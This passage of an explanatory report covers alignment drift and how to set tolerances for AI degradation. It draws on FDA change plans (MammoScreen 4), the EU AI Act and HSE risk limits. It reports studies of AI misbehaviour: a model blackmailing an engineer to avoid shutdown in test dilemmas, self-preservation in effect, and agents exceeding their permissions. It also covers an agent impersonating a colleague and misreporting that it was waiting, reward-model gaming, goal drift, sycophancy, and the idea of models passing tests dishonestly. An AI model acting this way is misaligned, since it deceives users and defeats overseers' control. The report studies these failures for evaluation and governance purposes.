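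Periodic full re-approval means retesting the whole system, including behaviours that the routine tests leave out. Feng, Emerson and Simon suggest that experts might do this every couple of years, with an automatic rule in between. Full re-approval is expensive, and if each re-approved version becomes the new reference, the system can still decline by 2 points per cycle. An absolute limit on the failure rate would stop that.

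All three remedies become harder to use when someone legitimately revises the target. Suppose the manufacturer of the shop's microwave ovens bans a cleaning product that its manual used to recommend. The January version of the assistant still recommends the product, so its failure rate under the new manual might be 6% instead of 2%. A margin of 1 point above January's rate would then permit 7%. The shop must set a new reference, either by rescoring old answers or by approving a new version from scratch.

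Re-approval against the new manual is the cleanest solution, but it erases the record of earlier drift. A company that revised its target whenever its allowance ran low would never exceed the allowance. To prevent this, the shop could score the version in use under both manuals on the day of the change, and carry forward the allowance already used on behaviour that the revision didn't affect.

### The Alignment Drift Hypothesis

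These remedies assume that the tests keep measuring alignment equally well. In 2025, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal examined what might happen if that assumption fails. Their Alignment Drift Hypothesis is that an AI system that starts out aligned will generally become misaligned after enough modifications if developers use fixed, unreliable tests to select each version for alignment. One of their examples is an agent whose long-term memory keeps growing. Developers correct the misalignment they can detect, but the kinds they can't detect accumulate as the memory grows.

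One argument for the hypothesis compares alignment to heat in a warm pot. Heat concentrated in a pot is a very specific arrangement, and random motion spreads it out. An aligned model is also a specific arrangement of weights and memory, so random changes should tend to spoil it. A burner can keep the pot warm until the gas runs out, and selection with a fixed test may similarly preserve alignment only for a while. When developers train a model for too long against a fixed reward model, it learns to exploit the reward model's flaws, for instance by using high-scoring words like "wedding".

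Clymer and his co-authors noticed that this argument also applies to a model that is misaligned but passes every test. Such a model is also a very specific arrangement, so random changes seem unlikely to produce one. The counting argument offers a possible reply. Only a few sets of goals count as aligned, while a model with almost any other goal might have reason to look aligned, so there may be many more ways to pass the tests dishonestly than honestly. As far as they knew, nobody had tested this claim on real models.

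They also simulated a population of 10,000 agents that differed in how readily they drifted and how easily tests could detect it. The agents that drift quickly tend to be caught early, so the survivors drift more and more slowly. The expected time until an agent drifts grows in proportion to the number of selection steps, t, so the chance of drifting at any one step is roughly c/t, for some constant c. Over many steps, these chances add up to roughly c × ln(t), so alignment falls with the logarithm of the number of steps. The population loses about as much alignment between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000.

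But the result depends on how many of the starting agents are slow to drift. If few are, a lot of misalignment becomes undetectable before the decline levels off. The model's steps also aren't defined as any real unit, such as a day or a major release, so a company can't use it to work out how many updates are safe.

In a second toy model, training corrects the misalignment that a detector finds, but every correction also makes the detector slightly less reliable. Alignment eventually collapses, unless weakening the detector also reduces some of the AI model's other abilities.

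The real experiments were small and inconclusive. The researchers fine-tuned two models and gave them dilemmas, such as whether to write misleading arguments against a law requiring off-switches for AI. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model hardly drifted. GPT-4o-mini became more misaligned and then less so, which the hypothesis doesn't predict.

Clymer and colleagues concluded that the hypothesis was probably false for the agents of the time. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had no training in honesty or harmlessness, yet its reasoning was still mostly benign. Most known misalignment seemed to come from a character in the pre-training data or a habit that training had rewarded, rather than from a goal the model had arrived at by chance. Even if drift is real, developers may improve their tests faster than it accumulates. One reader added that a model whose fine-tuning is damaged should move back towards its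 behaviour before fine-tuning, which would probably make it incoherent rather than secretly hostile.

These are good reasons to doubt that repeated updates will accidentally produce a hidden schemer, but weaker reasons to trust a fixed test, which can lose its value without any scheming.

### How a fixed test loses its value

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Anthropic to retrain Claude Sonnet 4, which had done badly on fictional dilemmas in which it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained it on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, and its misalignment rate on the test fell from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. But this training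 did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits.

Training on conversations in which the assistant advised a user about the user's own ethical dilemma did as well on the test as training on test-like dilemmas, with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and it did better on the audits. Both models would have passed a 5% limit on the blackmail test, despite their different audit results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had already released, was trained on test-like dilemmas. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

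A test can lose value even if nobody trains on anything like it. Suppose a company builds ten equally good candidates for each release and picks the one with the best score. If each score has a standard error of half a point, the winner will look about 0.8 points better than it is, and that advantage will disappear on new questions.

A company can therefore keep some test questions from the people who train and select its models, or replace the questions regularly. Questions are hard to keep secret with a rented model, because the provider receives them every time the customer runs the test. Replacing them makes results harder to compare over time. If the shop writes 2,000 new questions and the failure rate rises from 2% to 3.5%, the assistant may be worse or the questions may be harder.

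To find out, the shop could run the new questions on the January version. If that version is gone, it could run the old and new sets on the current version and treat the difference in scores as the difference in difficulty. Each such comparison adds some error, so after several renewals the shop would have the same problem as with a long chain of updates. It would do better to keep a few hundred old questions in a sealed set, use them perhaps once a year, and renew the rest. If scores on the renewed questions stay good while scores on the sealed set get worse, the routine test has probably stopped measuring what it used to.

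### Drift during a single task

An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. Like a chatbot in a long conversation, it can drift as its own earlier actions build up in the text it reads. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested this by having four models manage a simulated investment fund. Each step was a quarter of a year, in which the agent received a budget, read the news and bought or sold shares. Its goal was either to cut the portfolio's carbon emissions or to maximise profit, and it could not do both with the shares available.

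In some runs, news stories and emails from investors argued for the other goal without ever ordering a change. In others, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached $5 billion, then switch to cutting emissions and sell its high-emission shares. It had to notice for itself when it reached the threshold. The researchers compared each run with a baseline in which the agent had no such pressure or earlier goal, and calculated two scores:

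drift through action = share of budget invested in line with the goal (baseline) − the same share (test run)

drift through inaction = share of final portfolio held against the goal (test run) − the same share (baseline)

If an agent put 80% of its budget into low-emission shares in the baseline and 60% in the test, its score for action would be 0.2. If it ended with 30% of its portfolio in high-emission shares instead of 5%, its score for inaction would be 0.25. The researchers set negative results to zero before averaging over 20 runs, which pushes the average up. If the differences between runs had a standard deviation of 0.1, an agent that had not drifted would still score about 0.04. A tolerance on these scores would have to allow for this upward bias.

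Under pressure alone, action scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. Telling the agent that the goal it had been given was its only one removed most of the drift. Switching goals was harder for the agents, and GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after pursuing profit for 16 steps (about 15,000 tokens). Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs, and it drifted only slightly through inaction even after 64 steps (about 86,000 tokens).

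Inaction scores were consistently higher than action scores. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, bought the right shares after the switch but increasingly failed to sell the wrong ones. A monitor that checked only what the agent did would have missed these failures.

The length of the history alone explained little of the drift. When the researchers replaced the profit phase with a filler message of the same length, most drift scores fell sharply. Filling the history with meaningless replies from the agent produced more drift. This suggests that agents tend to continue their earlier pattern of behaviour, but most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

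### Newer agents

Arike and colleagues advised against using their test to compare future models, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet already found it too easy. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *Inherited Goal Drift*, where GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several other models from 2025 showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. But when these models took over a fund from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted from its goal, many continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the tests. Some put new money into the right shares but kept the wrong ones. So if a company upgrades the model partway through a long task, the new model could continue the old one's drift, and testing the new model from a clean start wouldn't show this.

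Menon and colleagues scored the state of the portfolio at each step, whereas the original action score covered all investments so far. Suppose an agent with the same budget every quarter invests all of it wrongly for 5 quarters, then sells those shares and behaves perfectly for 25. Its final score would be zero on the newer measure but about 0.17 on the older one. The newer measure suits harm that the agent can undo, but for leaked data or deleted files, the tolerance should count everything that happened.

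Coding agents have drifted too. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave agents a standing rule and 12 programming requests in a row. One rule was to skip a security check to save time, while comments in the code gave reasons to run it. GPT-5 mini obeyed the rule at first, but by the ninth request it broke the rule every time. Most of the drift in the study was towards security or privacy, so whether it was a failure depends on whether the target puts the operator's rule first. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that evaluators still have no accepted criterion for telling goal drift from sensible adaptation, such as changing priorities after new intelligence.

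An agent may also lose its instructions altogether. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found that seven models broke rules stated in the conversation history in 0% of cases before software summarised the history to shorten it, and in 30% afterwards.

The most recent evidence on ordinary work is more encouraging. In *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 built computer games from scratch, which typically took hours and around a thousand tool calls. Judging by the development logs, the agents rarely lost track of the goal. But nobody was pressing them to do something else, and a written game specification is a clearer goal than most office work provides.

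### Per hour, per task or per token

A tolerance for an agent's errors needs a unit, such as errors per hour or per token, and the choice of unit can determine which agent passes. In the game-building study, the median build took 2.6 hours with the fastest agent and 7.9 with the slowest. If both made the same number of serious errors per game, the slower one would make only a third as many per hour. Measuring errors per token creates the same problem. The 64-step profit phase in the trading test took GPT-4o mini about 70,000 tokens and Claude 3.5 Haiku about 115,000, so if both made the same number of errors, Haiku would have about 40% fewer per token merely because it wrote more.

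A limit per task is closer to what a customer cares about, but tasks vary in size. If an agent has an independent 0.1% chance of a serious error at each action, it has a 63% chance of making at least one in a task of 1,000 actions. To keep the risk for the whole task below 1%, the error rate per action would have to be about 1 in 100,000. Results on short tasks also may not carry over to long ones. In *Push Your Agent* (2026), agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 completed many jobs with 50 items but only 3 of 9 jobs with 100.

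An agent can also pass a per-task limit by getting little done. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) measured how often agents exceeded their permissions when they could have finished the task within them. Llama models exceeded their permissions in fewer than 18% of cases, but they completed only 27% to 63% of their tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the Qwen models completed at least 90% of their tasks and exceeded their permissions in 43% to 61% of cases. A buyer should therefore set a minimum completion rate alongside the limit.

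Sometimes only a few of an agent's actions matter. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that needed information from a colleague, Alex Turner. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes and 98 actions. Only the renamed account and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent, but each turn it waited would have lowered its error rate per turn.

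For harm of this kind, a limit on unauthorised changes to outside systems per completed task makes more sense than a rate per turn, with separate figures for short and long tasks. Wang and colleagues used an AI model to trace the errors in 95 failed runs and found that the original fault typically entered 18% of the way through, long before the failure became visible. A check at the end of those runs would have come too late to prevent any lasting damage. An hourly limit is still useful for staffing, since a person can review only so many alarms in an hour.

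The number of tokens in a conversation may be the best guide to when to repeat an agent's instructions. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) found that rule-breaking rose with the number of tokens, while the number of turns made almost no difference. Compliance with prohibitions fell the most. With descriptions of 20 extra tools in its context, Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16. It always included a required reference number, so checking only for that number would have missed the decline.

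Gamage proposes a "safe turn depth", the point at which compliance with a rule falls to 50%. For Mistral this was 10.6 turns, with a 95% interval from 5.0 to 16.7. 50% is a very low standard for safety, and Mistral was already breaking the rule in more than a quarter of replies at turn 5. For a rule against revealing passwords, an operator would need to choose a much higher level of compliance, measure how many tokens the agent can process before compliance drops below that level, and repeat the rule well before then.

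## Legal limits on change after approval: US medical devices and the EU AI Act

OpenAI decides for itself how much worse a new model may be than the last one, but a company that sells diagnostic software in the United States has to agree such limits with a regulator. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new application when a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A company that retrains its software every few months could have to apply many times, so in December 2022 Congress allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without applying again.

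The European Union's AI Act has a similar arrangement for systems it classes as high-risk, but it gives developers of general-purpose models more freedom to choose their own limits.

### What a change plan contains

The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), asks for a description of the planned changes, a method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. The 2024 edition explains these parts in detail. The changes must be specific enough to test, so a manufacturer can't just promise to improve the software. The manufacturer must set the pass marks in advance and include them in the testing protocol. In the assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control the risks.

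One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. The manufacturer may release the new version if false alarms fall significantly and sensitivity to real emergencies stays within a non-inferiority margin of the original device's. The FDA writes this margin as "z%" but expects a real plan to give a number where possible.

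In another version of the example, the retrained software turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new application before it can add prediction to the device's approved uses, because the plan included no way of testing predictions. A change of user can also fall outside a plan. A company with approval for software that helps doctors assess skin lesions can't offer the same analysis directly to patients.

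The FDA asks manufacturers to compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified one. This guards against the gradual loss that Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated, but only until the next full application. Most applicants must show that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device had a change plan, the law requires a comparison with the version before any changes under the plan. But once the FDA has cleared the changed version in a later application, that version can become the reference for the next device, and a small loss permitted under the plan could become part of the new baseline.

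When a change fails its test, the plan should commit the manufacturer to recording the failure and withholding the change. The manufacturer may test again if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. The FDA has good reason to limit retests, because an update that is worse by exactly the margin has a 2.5% chance of passing one test but a 12% chance of passing at least one of five.

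If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA can respond with seizure or an injunction.

### A plan with real numbers: MammoScreen 4

On 3 July 2025, the FDA (2025) cleared MammoScreen 4 together with a plan for later changes. The software, made by the French company Therapixel, marks suspicious areas on mammograms and scores them from 1 to 10 to help radiologists look for breast cancer. The plan lets Therapixel extend the software to images from more makes of X-ray machine. Therapixel expects to add GE machines without retraining the software, but it would need to retrain it to add a further manufacturer.

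The main measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the software gives a higher score to a randomly chosen mammogram with cancer than to one without. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Innolitics's transcription of the FDA's public summary lists the limits in the plan. The table gives the limits for whole mammograms. Separate limits apply to each breast and each suspicious area.

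| Images analysed | Reference AUC, with 95% interval | Relative limit: largest fall | Absolute limit: lowest AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D only | 0.89 (0.87–0.91) | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| 3D with 2D | 0.89 (0.87–0.91) | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| 3D with 2D, plus earlier 2D images | 0.93 (0.91–0.94) | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| 3D with synthetic 2D, plus earlier images of both kinds | 0.89 (0.84–0.93) | 0.05 | 0.84 |

Both limits apply to the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, so the measured result has to be better than the limit. Therapixel has to meet the relative limit for GE machines. For another manufacturer, the plan uses the relative limit in some comparisons and the absolute limit in others.

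The absolute limit is much more lenient. Suppose the software scores 0.87 on a new manufacturer's 2D images, with an interval from 0.85 to 0.89. It would pass the absolute limit of 0.84 but fail the relative limit, because the measured fall is already 0.02 and the interval for the difference must include larger falls.

The relative limit can also be hard to meet when nothing is wrong. In a study supporting the clearance, 1,475 patients each had images taken on two machines, and the 95% interval for the difference in AUC was the estimate ±0.025. At that precision, a new machine whose images were just as easy for the software to read would pass only about 35% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 4,700 patients. The software would also have to pass for each breast and each suspicious area.

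The looser limit of 0.05 applies where the reference AUC is least certain, which suggests that Therapixel set the margin partly by how much data it had, not only by how much harm a worse reading could do. There may be a clinical case for both 0.05 and 0.02, but the public summary doesn't give one. A fall of 0.02 means that the software would wrongly rank two more of every 100 pairs of mammograms. The effect on patients, including how many cancers are missed, also depends on which scores lead a radiologist to order more tests.

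MammoScreen 4 itself had to meet a stricter standard. The 95% interval for its improvement over MammoScreen 2 had to lie entirely above zero, although Therapixel called this a non-inferiority test. For whole mammograms, the AUC rose from 0.867 to 0.894, with an interval for the gain of 0.002 to 0.052. The two versions analysed images from different machines, so some of the gain may have come from the newer machine.

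Therapixel also ran three studies in which radiologists did better with the software than without it. Under the plan, it can approve a new machine by testing the software without radiologists. That is cheaper, but it can't show whether radiologists have begun to trust the scores too much.

Therapixel must email users at least two weeks before an update, and they can opt out during that time. This gives them more control than ChatGPT users had in April 2025, when an update made the chatbot flattering.

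### Drift without an update

A change plan controls the changes a manufacturer makes to its software. Performance can also fall when the software stays the same, for example because a hospital starts to treat older patients or buys a different scanner. On 30 September 2025, the FDA asked for public comments on how to detect and manage such declines. Newberger's *Request for Comments* (2025) reports that the agency wanted to hear about "current, practical approaches" to measuring performance in real use. MedTech Dive counted six sets of questions. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* notes that they also covered generative AI and what should trigger a reassessment.

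Comments on the FDA's request closed on 1 December 2025. The request doesn't oblige anyone to monitor a device or set a limit on drift. *NIST AI 800-4*, a survey of monitoring problems by Rao and colleagues published in March 2026, draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in spring 2025, before the FDA's request. The workshops included people from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts.

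Besides the missing baselines and deviation thresholds, participants described a shortage of reliable correct answers to compare a system's outputs with. In live use, these answers are often late, expensive or unavailable. Even in cancer screening, where a biopsy can confirm a cancer soon after the scan, doctors need later scans to confirm that a patient who seemed healthy really was. A hospital that checked only its biopsies would learn little about the cancers that both the software and the radiologist missed.

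One participant asked how to monitor drift when people act quickly on what the monitoring finds. Suppose a hospital adjusts its software's instructions every Friday to correct that week's errors. The software's failure rate might stay at 2% all year while the underlying model got steadily worse and the list of corrections grew. The hospital would need to run the model periodically without the corrections to see the decline.

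Rao and colleagues also found that participants wanted common standards for monitoring, but said that the right measure depends heavily on how people use the system. One complained that shared monitoring tools were hard to build because metrics were calculated differently for each use. A regulator could therefore probably standardise parts of a tolerance such as the reference version and time window more easily than the numerical limit.

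Another participant asked how anyone could trust companies' internal compliance monitoring given so many compliance failures. The survey collects such concerns from anonymous participants and published papers. It doesn't measure how common each problem is or recommend any thresholds.

### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest product rules to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Before selling one, the provider has to show that the system meets requirements on data quality, human oversight and accuracy, among others. Providers can usually do this assessment themselves, though AI in medical devices often needs an independent assessor.

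Under the EU AI Act, a provider needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that was not foreseen in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. An FDA change plan has a similar effect.

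The Act sets no threshold at which a fall in performance affects compliance. Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions, but they choose the level. Suppose a provider sells a self-learning recruitment tool with a stated accuracy of 92%, and a year later its accuracy is 90%. The fall would look unforeseen if the provider had documented an expected range of 91% to 93%, but with a range of 85% to 95% it could argue that nothing substantial had changed. Providers therefore have a reason to choose a wide range, which often needs no outside approval before the product goes on sale.

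The Act is stronger on monitoring after sale. Providers must have a plan for collecting and analysing data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its life. If the system no longer meets the requirements, they must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. They must also report serious incidents, generally within 15 days. These duties cover drift caused by changes in the world as well as by updates.

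Most of the high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026, or in August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and EU negotiators provisionally agreed in May 2026 to move the dates to December 2027 and August 2028. On that timetable, the recruitment tool's provider doesn't yet have to follow the rules on substantial modification. The duties on developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

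### What counts as acceptable risk for a general-purpose model

The EU published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. The Code's safety chapter covers the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm.

The Code lets developers choose their own limits, but asks them to decide in advance what would make each systemic risk acceptable. They normally define measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one that the current model has not reached. They also have to justify the tiers and leave a safety margin for errors in testing, later improvements in the model and safeguards that work less well than expected. If a risk is unacceptable, they must not go ahead with the model as it stands.

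OpenAI responded in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also covers its duties under a Californian law. If a model's remaining risk is too high, the company won't deploy it unless added safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. As a safety margin, it has treated some models as having crossed a capability threshold because it couldn't rule out that they had. It also records why it considers a model's risk acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail.

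The framework has three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. The top cyber tier closely resembles the "Critical" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI calls its cyber thresholds measurable, but the published tiers use words like "many" and "substantial" where a tester would need numbers. The company describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. It hasn't published any tiers for harmful manipulation, which it thinks is easier to address by monitoring models in use.

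The framework gives figures for severity. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. But the framework has no published figure for how likely such an incident would have to be before the risk became unacceptable, whether one in a thousand or one in a million.

The tiers are also poorly suited to detecting alignment drift, because they mostly describe what a model can do. An update could double how often a model deceives its users without making it better at deception, and the model would stay in the same tier. OpenAI decides at least every six months whether to revise its safety report on its most capable models, but doesn't consider a revision necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o from April 2025 might have qualified for this exception.

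OpenAI does have a broader commitment that could cover such a case. Under the EU rules, it will reassess a model if it has reasonable grounds to think that its justification for accepting the risk no longer holds. But someone has to notice the change first. A limit on how often the model deceives users in a fixed set of tests would give the company a clearer reason to act.

### Who sets the limit and who enforces it

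| System | Who proposes the limit | Who approves it before sale | What happens after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical device with a change plan | Manufacturer | FDA | The manufacturer doesn't release the update; if it does, the FDA can seek seizure or an injunction |
| High-risk system under the EU AI Act | Provider | Usually the provider; an independent assessor for some products | The provider corrects, withdraws or recalls the system; authorities can impose fines |
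| General-purpose model with systemic risk under the EU rules | Developer | The developer | The developer adds safeguards or holds back the model; the Commission can order restrictions or a recall and impose fines |

In all three cases, the company proposes the limit, but only the FDA has to agree to it before the company can rely on it. The FDA can therefore ask for more evidence or a tighter margin while the manufacturer still needs its approval. The Commission can investigate a general-purpose model and penalise its developer, but the model may already have reached millions of people by the time the Commission has to argue about what "acceptable" meant.

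The rules for changing a limit differ in the same way. A manufacturer that wants to loosen its change plan needs the FDA's authorisation before using the new version. OpenAI presents important framework changes to two boards, one at the OpenAI Foundation and one at its Irish subsidiary, and publishes them with its reasons within 30 days of the update. Outsiders can see that the company has moved a threshold, but possibly only after the new one is in use.

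Requiring approval in advance can delay useful updates, and a regulator may have fewer people who understand the latest models than the developer does. The FDA reduces the delay by approving a range of changes in one review. This works best when the manufacturer can predict what it will want to change.

### Could a general assistant have a change plan?

MammoScreen has one intended use, a list of compatible machines and an answer that doctors can eventually check. Even so, its plan has 15 reference scores, each with its own limits. ChatGPT has no comparable list of uses, and a single update might change how it writes code, comforts a grieving user and answers questions about medication. The FDA wants manufacturers to test the whole device after a change, including the functions they didn't mean to alter. Nobody could list all of those functions for a general assistant, or agree on a pass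 mark for each.

Many of a chatbot's answers also can't be checked against an independent test, the way a cancer detector's results can be checked against a biopsy. When two people graded chatbots' harmful advice for Kirgis and colleagues, their scores barely correlated. A regulator could still set a limit on a behaviour like flattery, but it would first have to decide whose judgment to use. The more a limit depends on that choice, the less it resembles a limit on a cancer detector's AUC.

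A general model is easier to regulate when its use is narrow. Suppose a hospital uses a model only to write discharge summaries from patients' records. The intended users are the ward's doctors, and a pharmacist can check whether each summary lists the right drugs and doses. The hospital could approve one version of the model and accept an update only if the rate of medication errors rises by less than an agreed margin. It could also ban other uses and have the software block unrelated requests.

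Narrowing the use makes errors easier to define, but measuring rare ones still takes many checks. If 0.5% of summaries contain a medication error, the hospital would need to check about 780 summaries per version to give an equally safe update an 80% chance of passing a test with a margin of 1 percentage point. But that margin would allow the error rate to triple. With a margin of 0.2 points, the hospital would need to check about 19,500 summaries per version. Having both versions summarise the same records would probably reduce this number, but the checking might still take the pharmacist months.

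Therapixel also controls its own software, but Facchini's audit showed that a hospital that rents a language model could lose the approved version at short notice. A change plan for the summary tool would therefore need either a contract that guarantees enough time to test a replacement or a model that the hospital can run itself.

Even a good plan for discharge summaries would cover little of the same model's behaviour in other uses. The model could pass every medication test while becoming more likely to help a stranger plan a cyberattack. The EU addresses this by regulating general models separately from the high-risk systems built on them, and a company that adapts a general system for a high-risk purpose can become responsible for it as a provider. Authorities can therefore demand precise limits for recruitment or medical uses without a single definition of acceptable behaviour. But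 the margin set for a hospital's system does not protect people who ask a general assistant for medical advice at home.

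## British tolerable-risk limits applied to AI: from harm to a permitted failure rate

The appliance shop allows unsafe repair advice to rise by 1 percentage point, and Therapixel allows its cancer detector's AUC to fall by 0.02. Neither margin comes with an estimate of how many people it might hurt. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, instead first decides how large a risk of death people should have to bear, then requires companies to keep the risk below that level.

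### Unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable risk

HSE first published its reasoning in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), after the inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor recommended that HSE issue guidelines. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) set out the framework for hazards in general.

The framework has three regions. An activity in the unacceptable region must become safer or stop, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it. In the broadly acceptable region, the risk is so small that HSE doesn't usually ask for more precautions. The tolerable region lies between them, and there people live with a risk in return for some benefit. Whoever creates the risk must make it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding precautions until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk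 it removes.

| HSE's limit | What it applies to | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 a year | Risk of death for a worker | About the most that large groups of workers, such as coalface miners and roofers, ordinarily accept |
| 1 in 10,000 a year | Risk of death for a member of the public from a large industrial plant | A tenth of the workers' limit, and about the average risk of dying in a traffic accident |
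| 1 in 1 million a year | Risk of death below which a hazard is broadly acceptable | About the risk of electrocution at home, and tiny beside the ordinary risks of life |
| 1 in 5,000 a year | Chance that one major site has an accident killing 50 or more people | Based on the risk that ministers judged just tolerable at the Canvey Island chemical and fuel installations, after improvements |

Most of these reasons describe what people already put up with, which doesn't prove they should. HSE calls the figures guidelines and has also considered what industry can achieve. For new nuclear stations, it adopted a stricter benchmark of 1 in 100,000 for the public, partly because new designs could meet it.

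HSE concedes that the upper limits "rarely bite", so in practice the ALARP duty matters more. In 1999/2000, for example, the death rate in construction was 1 in 21,438, far below the limit for workers. Public concern can also matter more than the limits. Gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in the late 1990s, roughly 38 deaths across Great Britain. This risk was in the broadly acceptable region, but HSE still took firm enforcement action because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks.

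HSE still uses the framework. In June 2025, it was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change the framework's principles. Its board noted in January 2026 that employers' existing duties cover risks from AI at work (HSE, 2026). The next examples apply the fatality figures to a chatbot as an illustration, which is not HSE policy.

### Converting a harm limit into a failure rate

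A harm limit becomes a limit on behaviour through a simple multiplication:

expected harm = interactions × failure rate × chance that a failure causes harm × severity

Suppose, using invented figures, that a chatbot's 100 million users each send 10 messages a day, or a billion messages in total. If one reply in 100,000 is a failure, there are 10,000 failures a day. If one failure in 1,000 harms someone, ten people are harmed each day. If one harm in 100 is fatal, one person dies about every ten days, or about 36 people a year.

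Averaged over all users, the annual risk of death is about 1 in 2.7 million, which HSE's figures would class as broadly acceptable. But if all the deaths occurred among the 0.07% of users who, by OpenAI's estimate, show possible signs of psychosis or mania, the risk to those users would be about 1 in 1,900, five times the limit for the public. In its nuclear assessments, HSE considers the person at greatest risk, and a chatbot company would need to do the same.

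Rearranging the formula gives the permitted failure rate:

permitted failure rate = harm limit / (interactions × chance that a failure causes harm × severity)

The permitted failure rate depends on whether the limit applies to total harm or to each person's risk. The next table keeps the assumptions above and varies only the number of users. The limit of one harm a day counts every harm equally, so its calculation leaves out severity.

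| Users | Messages a day | Permitted rate if the limit is one harm a day | Permitted rate if the limit is a 1 in 1 million annual risk of death per user | Deaths a year at that individual limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 36,500 | 1 |
| 10 million | 100 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 36,500 | 10 |
| 100 million | 1 billion | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 36,500 | 100 |
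| 1 billion | 10 billion | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 36,500 | 1,000 |

An individual limit stays the same as a product grows, so total deaths can grow too. A limit on total harm permits a lower failure rate as use grows, so a company whose traffic increases tenfold could breach it without any drift. A tolerance based on total harm should therefore state the amount of use it assumes. Above 200 million messages a day, the permitted rate in this example falls below 1 in 200,000, the lowest rate that OpenAI expects to measure with its simulated deployments.

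If each company had its own allowance for total harm, ten companies with small chatbots could together do ten times the permitted harm. HSE saw the same problem with reactors and argued that society should consider the risk from the whole family of plants. An allowance also has to cover every kind of failure. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a "risk budget", a limit on the risk from each component of an AI system. If ten behaviours shared the allowance equally, each would be allowed a tenth of the failure rate in the table.

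The formula multiplies uncertain numbers, so their errors multiply too. Suppose the company knows the failure rate to within a factor of 2, the severity to within a factor of 3, and the chance that a failure causes harm to within a factor of 10. If all three are wrong in the same direction, the estimate of expected harm is wrong by a factor of 60. If the errors are independent and the ranges are 95% intervals on a logarithmic scale, the combined uncertainty is about 14-fold either way, so the 95% interval around the estimate of 36 deaths is about 3 to 500. Knowing the failure rate perfectly would only reduce the factor from 14 to 13. Once a company can measure failures reasonably well, it would learn more by checking what happened to users in a sample of them than by measuring the failure rate more precisely.

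The shop can now give a reason for its margin. Suppose its assistant answers 100,000 repair questions a year and one unsafe reply in 10,000 leads to an injury. If the rate of unsafe replies rises by 1 percentage point, the assistant gives 1,000 more of them a year, which means one more injury every ten years. With the same margin, a manufacturer whose assistant answers 10 million questions a year would cause ten more injuries every year. The shop might decide that the margin is reasonable, but the manufacturer would struggle to defend it.

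### Proposals to set risk limits for AI

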